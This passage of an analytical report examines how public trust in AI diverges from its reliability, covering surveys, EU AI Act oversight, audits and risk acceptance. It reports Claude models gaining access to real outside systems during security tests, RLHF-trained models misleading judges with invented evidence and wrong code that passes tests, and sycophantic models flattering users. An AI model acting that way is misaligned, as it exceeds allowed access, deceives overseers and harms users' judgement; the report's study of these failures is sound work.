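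The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 20% of people worldwide trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Only about one person in ten used chatbots for news, so the 20% mainly reflects the opinions of people who did not. Among users, 44% trusted the news they got from chatbots.

In the foreword, EBU and BBC managers call the British public's confidence misplaced. Whether it was depends on what people meant by trust. If they meant that they could repeat any answer without checking it, a third of adults were trusting AI too much. If they meant that its answers were usually accurate, they were right, since about 80% of them had no significant accuracy problem. The same result counts against people who think chatbots usually get the news wrong. To find out who was mistaken, researchers would have to ask people how many answers out of ten they expected to be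 accurate.

A single level of trust would be a poor guide because reliability varies by question and by assistant. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With sourcing included, 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem, mainly because of poor sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. A user who accepted simple facts and checked fast-moving or disputed stories would do better than one who trusted every answer equally.

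The assistants tested in 2025 are now out of date, and they were already improving. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% of the BBC's own answers in the second. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 when it called for new rules on AI, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

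Newer tests of other kinds have had mixed results. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes a comparison by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, when Russia had in fact shelled it. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge such claims, so someone who avoided chatbots and searched the web could have ended up worse informed.

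But Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that lent credibility to conspiracy theories. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new benchmark, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact also says that chatbots have "a confidence problem". None of these tests repeats the 2025 study closely enough to show how far error rates have fallen since.

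### Does low trust mean under-trust?

Only 17% of people who do not use chatbots trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 44% of those who do. Non-users may underestimate chatbots because they have not seen how good the answers are. But people who already trust chatbots may simply be the ones who choose to use them. An invented detail in a fluent answer is easy to miss, so users may also overestimate chatbots. The gap alone therefore does not show which group judges chatbots more accurately.

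People who avoid AI do not necessarily doubt that it works. About half of US adults never use chatbots. When Gottfried and colleagues asked them why, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, more than named concerns about privacy or accuracy. Someone who has no use for a chatbot loses nothing by avoiding it, however accurate it is. The people most likely to under-trust AI are those who have a use for it but avoid it because they overestimate how often it makes mistakes.

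Some negative opinions may result from a belief that AI is highly capable. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. An AI system that kept making mistakes would be less of a threat to jobs. The same reasoning applies to the 73% who told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More reliable systems might increase both worries.

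Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of AI experts but only 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%.

The gap between experts' and the public's forecasts shows that at least one group is wrong, but not which. The public may underestimate AI on technical matters. But these are forecasts about society, where outcomes depend on how hospitals and schools use AI as well as on how often it is right. AI experts may not know much about either institution. They also work in a field that attracts people who expect good things of AI, and many of them benefit from the field's growth.

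### Why trust differs between countries

Trust in AI varies far more between countries than the AI systems themselves do. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of people in Nigeria were willing to trust AI, compared with 25% in Finland. The average was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Opinions collected by Stanford HAI for 2025 were very favourable in Indonesia and China and among the least favourable in Japan. Yet American and Chinese companies train almost all of the world's most-used models, according to Our World in Data. Differences in model quality therefore cannot explain most of the gap in trust.

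Language is not a good explanation either. Chatbots generally work well in English, but fewer than half of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were willing to trust AI. The EBU and BBC found high error rates in every language they tested.

People's uses for AI and their alternatives to it may matter more. In emerging economies, 82% of people had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI fills gaps there, for example where doctors are scarce. If so, Nigerians and Finns could both be sensible, because an imperfect system is worth more to people with few alternatives.

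The share of people concerned about AI's risks was about the same in emerging economies (78%) as in advanced ones (79%). If people in poorer countries were simply more inclined to agree with survey statements, they should have expressed more concern as well.

Trust in institutions probably plays a part too. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, perhaps because people trust doctors. The sample may also have widened the gap. The survey was online, so in countries where many people lack internet access, it may have included too many younger, richer and university-educated people, who trusted AI more.

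In Egypt, 83% of survey respondents thought AI systems were accurate and provided a helpful service, compared with about half in Finland. Different needs could explain different views of helpfulness, but accuracy depends much less on who is using the system. Unless Egyptians and Finns use AI for very different tasks, many people in at least one of the countries are probably mistaken about its accuracy. The survey doesn't show which, because the researchers did not test the systems respondents had in mind.

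### Has opinion changed as AI improved?

AI became much more capable between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but Americans' overall opinion of it hardly changed. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 50% to 52%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The big change had come earlier, between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. These are Pew Research Center's figures for people who were more concerned than excited:

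| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Overall concern has been steady since 2023, but it rose by 13 percentage points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Both groups saw the same improvements in AI, so those improvements alone cannot explain the opposite trends. Job prospects may partly explain the rise among young people, since the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

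Use kept growing while overall opinion stayed the same. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in early 2026, up from 34% a year earlier, although a change in the question may explain part of the increase. Worldwide, the share using chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%.

Pew's question is about excitement and concern, and someone who believes that AI makes fewer mistakes than last year can be more worried about it for that reason. These findings therefore don't prove that people failed to notice that AI had become more reliable.

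On questions closer to reliability, trust also fell while AI was improving. In 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on them fell from 52% to 43%. Gillespie and colleagues think people learned more about AI's limitations as they used it. If people had trusted AI too much in 2022, the fall could have brought their trust closer to the level that AI's reliability justified.

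The word "AI" may also have come to mean something different to respondents. The 2022 survey was done just before ChatGPT came out, and Enock and Margetts point out that people answering such early surveys may have been thinking of face recognition or targeted advertising. By 2026, chatbots were the first technology that about three in ten Americans associated with AI. A person who trusted face recognition in 2022 and distrusted a chatbot in 2024 would lower average trust without having changed their mind about either.

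## What should governance aim at when acceptance and reliability come apart?

Governments can respond in four broad ways when public acceptance of AI doesn't match its reliability. They can raise public trust so that more people use AI, raise reliability and let trust follow, help people match their trust to reliability, or build institutions that protect people regardless of what they think of AI. Most laws mix these aims, which conflict when people like an unreliable system or reject a reliable one. Patients at one of the two imaginary hospitals like X-ray software that misses a third of pneumonia cases, while patients at the other refuse accurate software because its maker once sold patient records.

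### Four aims and what they recommend

The main argument for raising trust is that an accurate system does no good if nobody uses it. Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, adds that people who trust others can give up control and save effort, while distrust ruins reputations and leads to boycotts. But Bareis also calls distrust a "healthy watchdog mechanism" that can expose badly run systems and weak regulators.

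A regulator could set accuracy standards and withdraw products that fail them, without trying to change public opinion. This assumes people will notice the improvement and respond to it.

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people need to place trust well, giving it to the trustworthy and refusing it to others, rather than simply trust more. According to Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, her approach calls for evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. O'Neill doubted that publishing more information would be enough, since people cannot use information they have no means of checking.

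Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes building distrust into the institutions that oversee AI. Democracies hold elections and let courts review decisions because officials may be incompetent or dishonest. Laux applies the same reasoning to AI's overseers, who should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide in groups, hold limited powers, answer to courts and work in the open. These safeguards would operate even if the public trusted neither the AI nor its overseers, though Laux hopes they would also earn trust.

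| Aim | Popular software that misses a third of cases | Accurate software that patients refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Raise trust to increase uptake | Leave it alone, unless a scandal threatens confidence in AI | Reassure patients and promote the software |
| Raise reliability and let trust follow | Improve or withdraw it | Wait for patients to notice how good it is |
| Help people match trust to reliability | Tell patients and doctors how often an all-clear is wrong | Publish its results beside the radiologists' results, and evidence on how the company handles records |
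| Build institutions that work without public trust | Test it, and withdraw it if it fails, however popular it is | Inspect the company's handling of records, punish abuses and let patients opt out |

A regulator who only wanted people to use AI would have no reason to investigate popular software. Promoting a system makes sense only after testing has shown that it is reliable, and a policy of raising trust does not provide that testing. If officials measure success by public approval, companies can also meet that measure through marketing.

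Improving the software would help patients at the first hospital, but trust may not follow reliability. In the countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, trust in AI fell while AI was improving. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study responded only weakly to a tool's error rate.

Evidence can help people place trust well only if it addresses their concerns. An accuracy figure won't help patients who are worried about their records. Ho and Caals also point out that nobody has the resources to carefully evaluate everything they depend on. Patients will usually have to rely on someone else's judgement.

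Independent institutions are the best protection at the first hospital, because an inspector who can withdraw faulty software does not have to persuade patients that it is faulty. They can do less at the second, because patients may keep refusing the software after the company has reformed. Institutions can also fail, as the Post Office did when it investigated and prosecuted the subpostmasters itself.

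A reasonable policy would use independent checks for risks that people cannot assess or avoid, and give people usable evidence for the choices they make themselves. Officials should still monitor uptake, since low use of a sound system may mean that people trust it too little. But uptake is a poor target, because higher uptake is good only if the system merits it.

### The EU AI Act's aim and its postponed duties

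The EU's AI Act aims both to increase the use of AI and to control its risks. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) quotes Article 1, under which the Act is meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and notes that the Act sets no explicit goal for people's trust. According to Laux and colleagues, the European Commission had already pressed for uptake in 2020, when it wanted public services, especially healthcare and transport, to adopt AI rapidly.

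The Commission planned to make AI trustworthy through regulation so that people would trust it. Bareis objects that EU documents never define trust and that their reasoning is nearly circular, presenting AI as trustworthy because the EU regulates it. Laux and colleagues had already faulted the proposal for equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

Ho and Caals are more favourable. They describe the Act's requirements as proxies for trustworthiness, which are signs people can use to judge a system they cannot examine themselves. Providers, users and authorities each check part of the system, so no patient has to check all of it. Such a proxy supports well-placed trust only if sound systems are more likely to have it than faulty ones. Bareis doubts that companies will assess their own products strictly when doing so would cost them money.

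Ho and Caals also identify a setting where the usual proxies are not enough. The Act lets companies try out new systems in real-world tests and in regulatory sandboxes supervised by an authority. Because the evidence about a system is still incomplete at that stage, Ho and Caals argue that trust has to be participatory, with those involved helping to work out what counts as a sign of trustworthiness.

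Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, have yet to take effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

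The delay could prolong both kinds of error. It gives makers of faulty systems more time before they must meet the Act's requirements, although other laws, including those on medical devices, still apply. It also postpones official assessments that could reassure users who doubt sound systems. Because of the delay, nobody yet knows how well the high-risk rules work in practice.

### Can human oversight make up for a faulty system?

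Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

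Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. It could still help with both, because an overseer who understood a system's capacities might defer to it more. But a company could more easily show that it warned users against over-reliance than that it helped them recognise when the system was right.

Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since planted errors misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had AI training. But in another trial, cues about the likely accuracy of each recommendation raised physicians' scores. This suggests that overseers need information about each case more than a general warning.

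Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what all of these policies require, citing research that people often miss an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

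His second argument is that these policies can make matters worse by legitimising faulty algorithms. Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that often accuses honest claimants of fraud. Critics might block the plan if the software decided alone. If the office promises that an official will review every accusation, the plan sounds safe, though the official may approve nearly all of them. When the errors come to light, the office can blame the official, and those who built or bought the software escape responsibility.

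Green's first argument has strong support for some tasks, both from the experiments on automation bias and from Agarwal and colleagues' study of radiologists. The argument about legitimacy has less direct support, because we cannot tell from reading policies how often an oversight rule led an agency to adopt software it would otherwise have rejected. Aoki's experiment on care plans supports part of it, since more people trusted the AI-assisted plan when they heard a human was still involved.

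Human involvement may be worth having even when it does not improve accuracy. A claimant may need someone who can hear an explanation, correct a record or grant an exception. An official can do these tasks well without being able to detect the algorithm's errors. Laux distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from involvement in correcting it afterwards, and argues that each needs its own safeguards.

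Green would place the burden on the institution instead of the individual overseer. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The popular X-ray software would fail at the first step because nobody has tested it. The accurate software might pass that step, but the public could still reject it, and Green's proposal leaves open whether they would be right to do so.

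Showing that oversight works would require testing people and software together. A rule that only requires a doctor to be present, for example, would not reveal whether the doctor makes the results worse. A hospital could test this by inserting a few errors into the software's output for old cases, mixing these with cases the software got right, and recording how often doctors corrected the errors and accepted the correct output. If doctors made the results worse, the hospital could change how they used the software or stop using it.

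### Does the word "trustworthy" change what people think?

An easier way to influence trust is to change what companies and governments call their systems. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested this in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* with 478 participants recruited online. Each participant read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then judged three scenarios about AI that assists drivers and answered eight questions about their attitudes to it.

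The "trustworthy AI" label did not significantly change how much people blamed the AI or held it accountable, their confidence in driving with it, their belief in its competence, their intention to use it, or their overall acceptance of it. But people who had read about "trustworthy AI" were more inclined to think that it would be easy to learn to use and that it cared about their well-being.

The result for ease of use is weak. With eight independent questions and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will appear significant even if the label has no effect. The result for well-being remains significant after a standard correction for testing several questions. But the guidelines had said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so participants may have been repeating what they had read.

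Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers and policymakers would lose nothing by speaking of "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Their experiment supports this for a short text about driver assistance, but it had no group without a label, so it cannot show whether both labels raised acceptance. It also did not test an official certificate, which might influence people more because someone has supposedly checked the product.

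The experiment gives little reason to prefer the word "trustworthy" if the aim is to get more people to use AI. The word may even do harm if the aim is for trust to match reliability, since it might encourage people to believe that software cares about them. A useful label would describe what the system does, how often it succeeds and under what conditions. The experiment did not vary the AI's reliability, so it does not show whether any label helps people tell a good system from a bad one.

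### What incident reports add

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as deaths or serious damage to health, to national authorities. These reports can reveal failures that customers never hear about, but only if someone in the company finds the incident and recognises it as one.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard this can be even for a company that is looking. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026. The search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of records. In August, while gathering material to share with the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic found the missing records and discovered a fourth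 incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar or worse severity.

The prospect of an outside check therefore led Anthropic to improve its own account. It is unclear whether the company would otherwise have found the missing records. The later search was much broader, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan had picked out, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises incidents involving Claude models.

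Companies also decide how to describe what they find. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a technical misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, an explanation it later retreated from. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour had been misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Authorities that receive incident reports therefore need the underlying records as well as the company's explanation.

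Reporting duties miss under-trust for the same reason incident records do. Regulators could partly make up for this by asking hospitals to check whether available software would have caught diagnoses that doctors missed in a sample of old X-rays.

### What an outside audit can establish

The United States is relying on voluntary commitments to bring in outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September.

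METR's work at Anthropic suggests what such auditors may be able to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) is unlikely. Two of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The report also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

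Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

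An outside check can thus establish whether the evidence supports a developer's conclusion, and why. The reason matters because models are becoming more capable. If people are safe because a model could not do much harm, the assurance may not hold for the next model. A reader who saw only that METR and Anthropic agreed on "low" would miss this.

The reviewers could also compare the public report with a fuller internal version. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders with this access can find gaps that the public cannot, because the public sees only what the company publishes.

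The October review could not establish that the internal report was complete or accurate, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from that report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but with this veto in place, readers cannot assume that a critical review would always be published.

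Even when evaluators have greater access, readers may be unable to check their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal and share its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

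Outside reviewers can still disagree with a company on important points. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

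Auditing therefore does not remove the need for trust. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and has less reason to please. Anthropic says in its announcement that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The commitment to have companies hire their own auditors could conflict with that standard if the auditors need the fees, as Laux and colleagues feared in the EU's case.

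Audits are also limited by the science behind them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. AI auditors may therefore have to rely on judgement, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can develop standards, but this is hard to reconcile with a company's wish to protect its secrets.

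X-ray software is easier to audit. An independent tester can measure its accuracy and publish the results without revealing how the software works. Regulators can therefore demand much firmer evidence about the software's error rate than anyone can yet provide about catastrophic misalignment.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

An audit can estimate a risk, but someone must still decide whether it is low enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would give experts the leading role in that decision. As Laux and colleagues summarise this position, laypeople and politicians regularly misjudge the costs and benefits of a new technology. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein describes probability neglect, in which people who vividly imagine a disaster pay little attention to how unlikely it is. A government that followed such fears might ban a technology that would have saved lives.

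In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic gave a different explanation of why experts and the public disagree. He reported that experts' ratings of a hazard closely followed the number of deaths they expected it to cause each year, while laypeople also considered whether it was unfamiliar, whether they could control it and whether it could kill many people at once. Considering these other factors can be reasonable. Someone who knows that two technologies kill equally many people can still have reason to prefer the one whose risks people choose for themselves.

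Even choosing how to measure risk can involve a value judgment. Slovic later gave the example of American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. A mining company might use the first figure to call the industry safer, and a union might use the second to call it more dangerous, though both figures are accurate. A regulator of driverless cars has to choose whether to count deaths or injuries, per mile or per trip, and among passengers or everyone on the road.

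Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues made the disagreement with Sunstein explicit in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argued that people's views about risk often express their idea of a good society, so experts who dismiss those views as errors overrule people's values without debating them. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that a mistaken belief about the facts is still mistaken when it has cultural roots.

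Both arguments are sound, but each applies to only part of a decision. If people oppose robotaxis because they think robotaxis crash more often than human drivers, evidence about crash rates is relevant to their objection. That evidence doesn't address a different objection, from people who know the crash rates but want a driver who can be held responsible. A government should find out which objection people have before it corrects the public or defers to it.

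Studies of driverless cars suggest that people want them to be much safer than human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people to accept or reject various levels of traffic risk. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth of the current level.

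Waymo's cars have about 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which makes them six to seven times as safe by that measure. That would meet the threshold for tolerable risk but not the hundredfold threshold. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues asked about a different measure of risk, and their respondents do not represent the people in Waymo's cities.

The high demands may partly reflect mistakes. In three studies with 4,566 participants, reported in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan traced the demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. A careful driver has good reason to ask for more than average safety, but most drivers cannot be much safer than the typical driver. The belief also matters little when deciding whether to take a taxi, since the passenger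 would not be driving either way.

Delaying driverless cars until they are very safe can lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compared allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in most scenarios, partly because the cars would keep improving.

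Public reaction can change that calculation. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on the trips that driverless cars could take over, and that cars five times as safe are ten years away. Using cars that are 10% safer than human drivers until then would save 10 lives a year, or 100 in total. But if an early crash led to a ban that delayed the much safer cars by two years, the delay would result in 160 more deaths, because those cars would have saved 80 lives a year. Experts who ignored acceptance could therefore choose the wrong date to introduce driverless cars, even if they cared only about deaths.

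This gives a government a reason to take public fears into account, but not to treat them as correct. It could start with a small number of cars, publish their crash records, and let an independent body take them off the road. The public would get evidence and control before being asked to accept a large risk.

### When may a public refuse a reliable system?

A public may rightly refuse a reliable system if it would object even to one that made no errors. Laux and colleagues mention software that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods in the Netherlands and software that profiled families in Denmark to find vulnerable children. Public criticism led authorities to stop using systems of this kind. Suppose a fraud detector were perfectly accurate but an authority used it only in poor areas. Residents of those areas could accept every result as correct and still reasonably object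 that people who committed the same fraud in rich areas went free.

People may refuse a system because they lack good evidence that it is reliable, or because they have reason to doubt official assurances. In these cases, the authority should provide better evidence, perhaps from a tester they help choose.

Refusing accurate AI for oneself is easier to justify than refusing it for others. A patient who rejects accurate X-ray software mostly risks their own health. A town that votes to keep the software out of its hospital also decides for patients who wanted it, some of whom may go undiagnosed without it. The majority therefore needs a better reason than dislike of the company that makes it. Where possible, the hospital can offer the software to those who want it and let others ask for a radiologist, though running both services may cost more.

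A passenger can choose a human driver over a robotaxi, but a pedestrian has to share the road with whatever cars the city permits, so individual choice cannot settle the matter. Permitting robotaxis exposes pedestrians to software they may not have accepted, while banning them leaves pedestrians exposed to human drivers who may be more dangerous. Neither policy has everyone's consent, so the city owes an explanation to the people who will be injured under whichever one it chooses, including those injured by human drivers if it bans safer robotaxis.

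## What should model design aim at when acceptance and reliability come apart?

A developer can train a language model to give answers that people approve of, answers that are correct, or some mixture. The choice often makes little difference, because people usually prefer correct answers. It matters when people cannot tell which answer is correct or would rather hear something else. In those cases, training on approval can make a model more popular but less trustworthy.

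### How training on approval works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, users ask a question, see answers from two models and say which is better.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's preferences.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model stands in for people because asking them about every answer would cost too much.

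Developers commonly fit the scores with this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a medical question has a cautious right answer and a confident wrong one, and people prefer the wrong one 73% of the time. The formula fits their choices if the wrong answer scores one point higher. Training then makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, even though nobody wanted it to mislead people.

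### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training. The researchers used two small models, one for questions about long texts and one for programming problems. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People judged output from before and after RLHF without being told which was which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

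RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved of the output more often and judged it less accurately.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Rise in approval of wrong output (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 23.5 |
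| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 |

After RLHF, the question-answering model more often defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed people's tests despite being wrong. People wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, while the full set that defined correctness had about 34. Because too few human judgements were available to train the programming model, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which predicted one person's approval almost as well as another person's judgement did.

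The experiment shows what can happen when people are poor judges. Even before RLHF, they misjudged more than 40% of the answers to two-option questions, where guessing would be wrong half the time. Approval is probably a better guide when people have more time or know the subject. The models are also older and far weaker than current ones. But more capable models take on harder tasks, and their mistakes may be harder to spot.

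Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading output from the model's internal activity. Their method was almost perfect at detecting flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but did no better than chance at detecting this output. Developers therefore cannot assume that a detector built for deliberate deception will catch the side effects of ordinary training.

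### Answers that tell people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

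The researchers also gave the models statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Of the responses that clearly approved or disapproved, 47% approved. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of roughly 6,600 responses were that clear, so explicit endorsements made up about a tenth of the total. The researchers report that the models still endorsed actions much more often than people did when the remaining responses were counted in other ways.

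They then tested how sycophancy affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute that Reddit readers had judged against them, and read a response that either agreed or disagreed with them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who received agreement felt more certain that they were right and were less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disagreement.

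People also trusted the sycophantic AI more. In the live chats and one of the imagined disputes, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A developer who judged the two versions by trust or repeat use would choose the sycophantic one.

In the live chats, some of this preference may have been reasonable. According to an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", regardless of who was to blame. A user who had done nothing wrong had good reason to distrust the second chatbot. The imagined disputes are better evidence of misplaced trust because outside readers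 had already judged them.

Lowering trust did not protect people from being influenced by responses that agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a response came from a person and others that it came from AI. The second group trusted it less, but agreement affected both groups' judgements about equally.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model. The update flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

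OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

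Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so a model that had become better at winning approval would do well in it.

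OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. OpenAI's own account does not show how much each change contributed to the problem, but the company had little reason to exaggerate its mistake.

### Why a test can reward guessing

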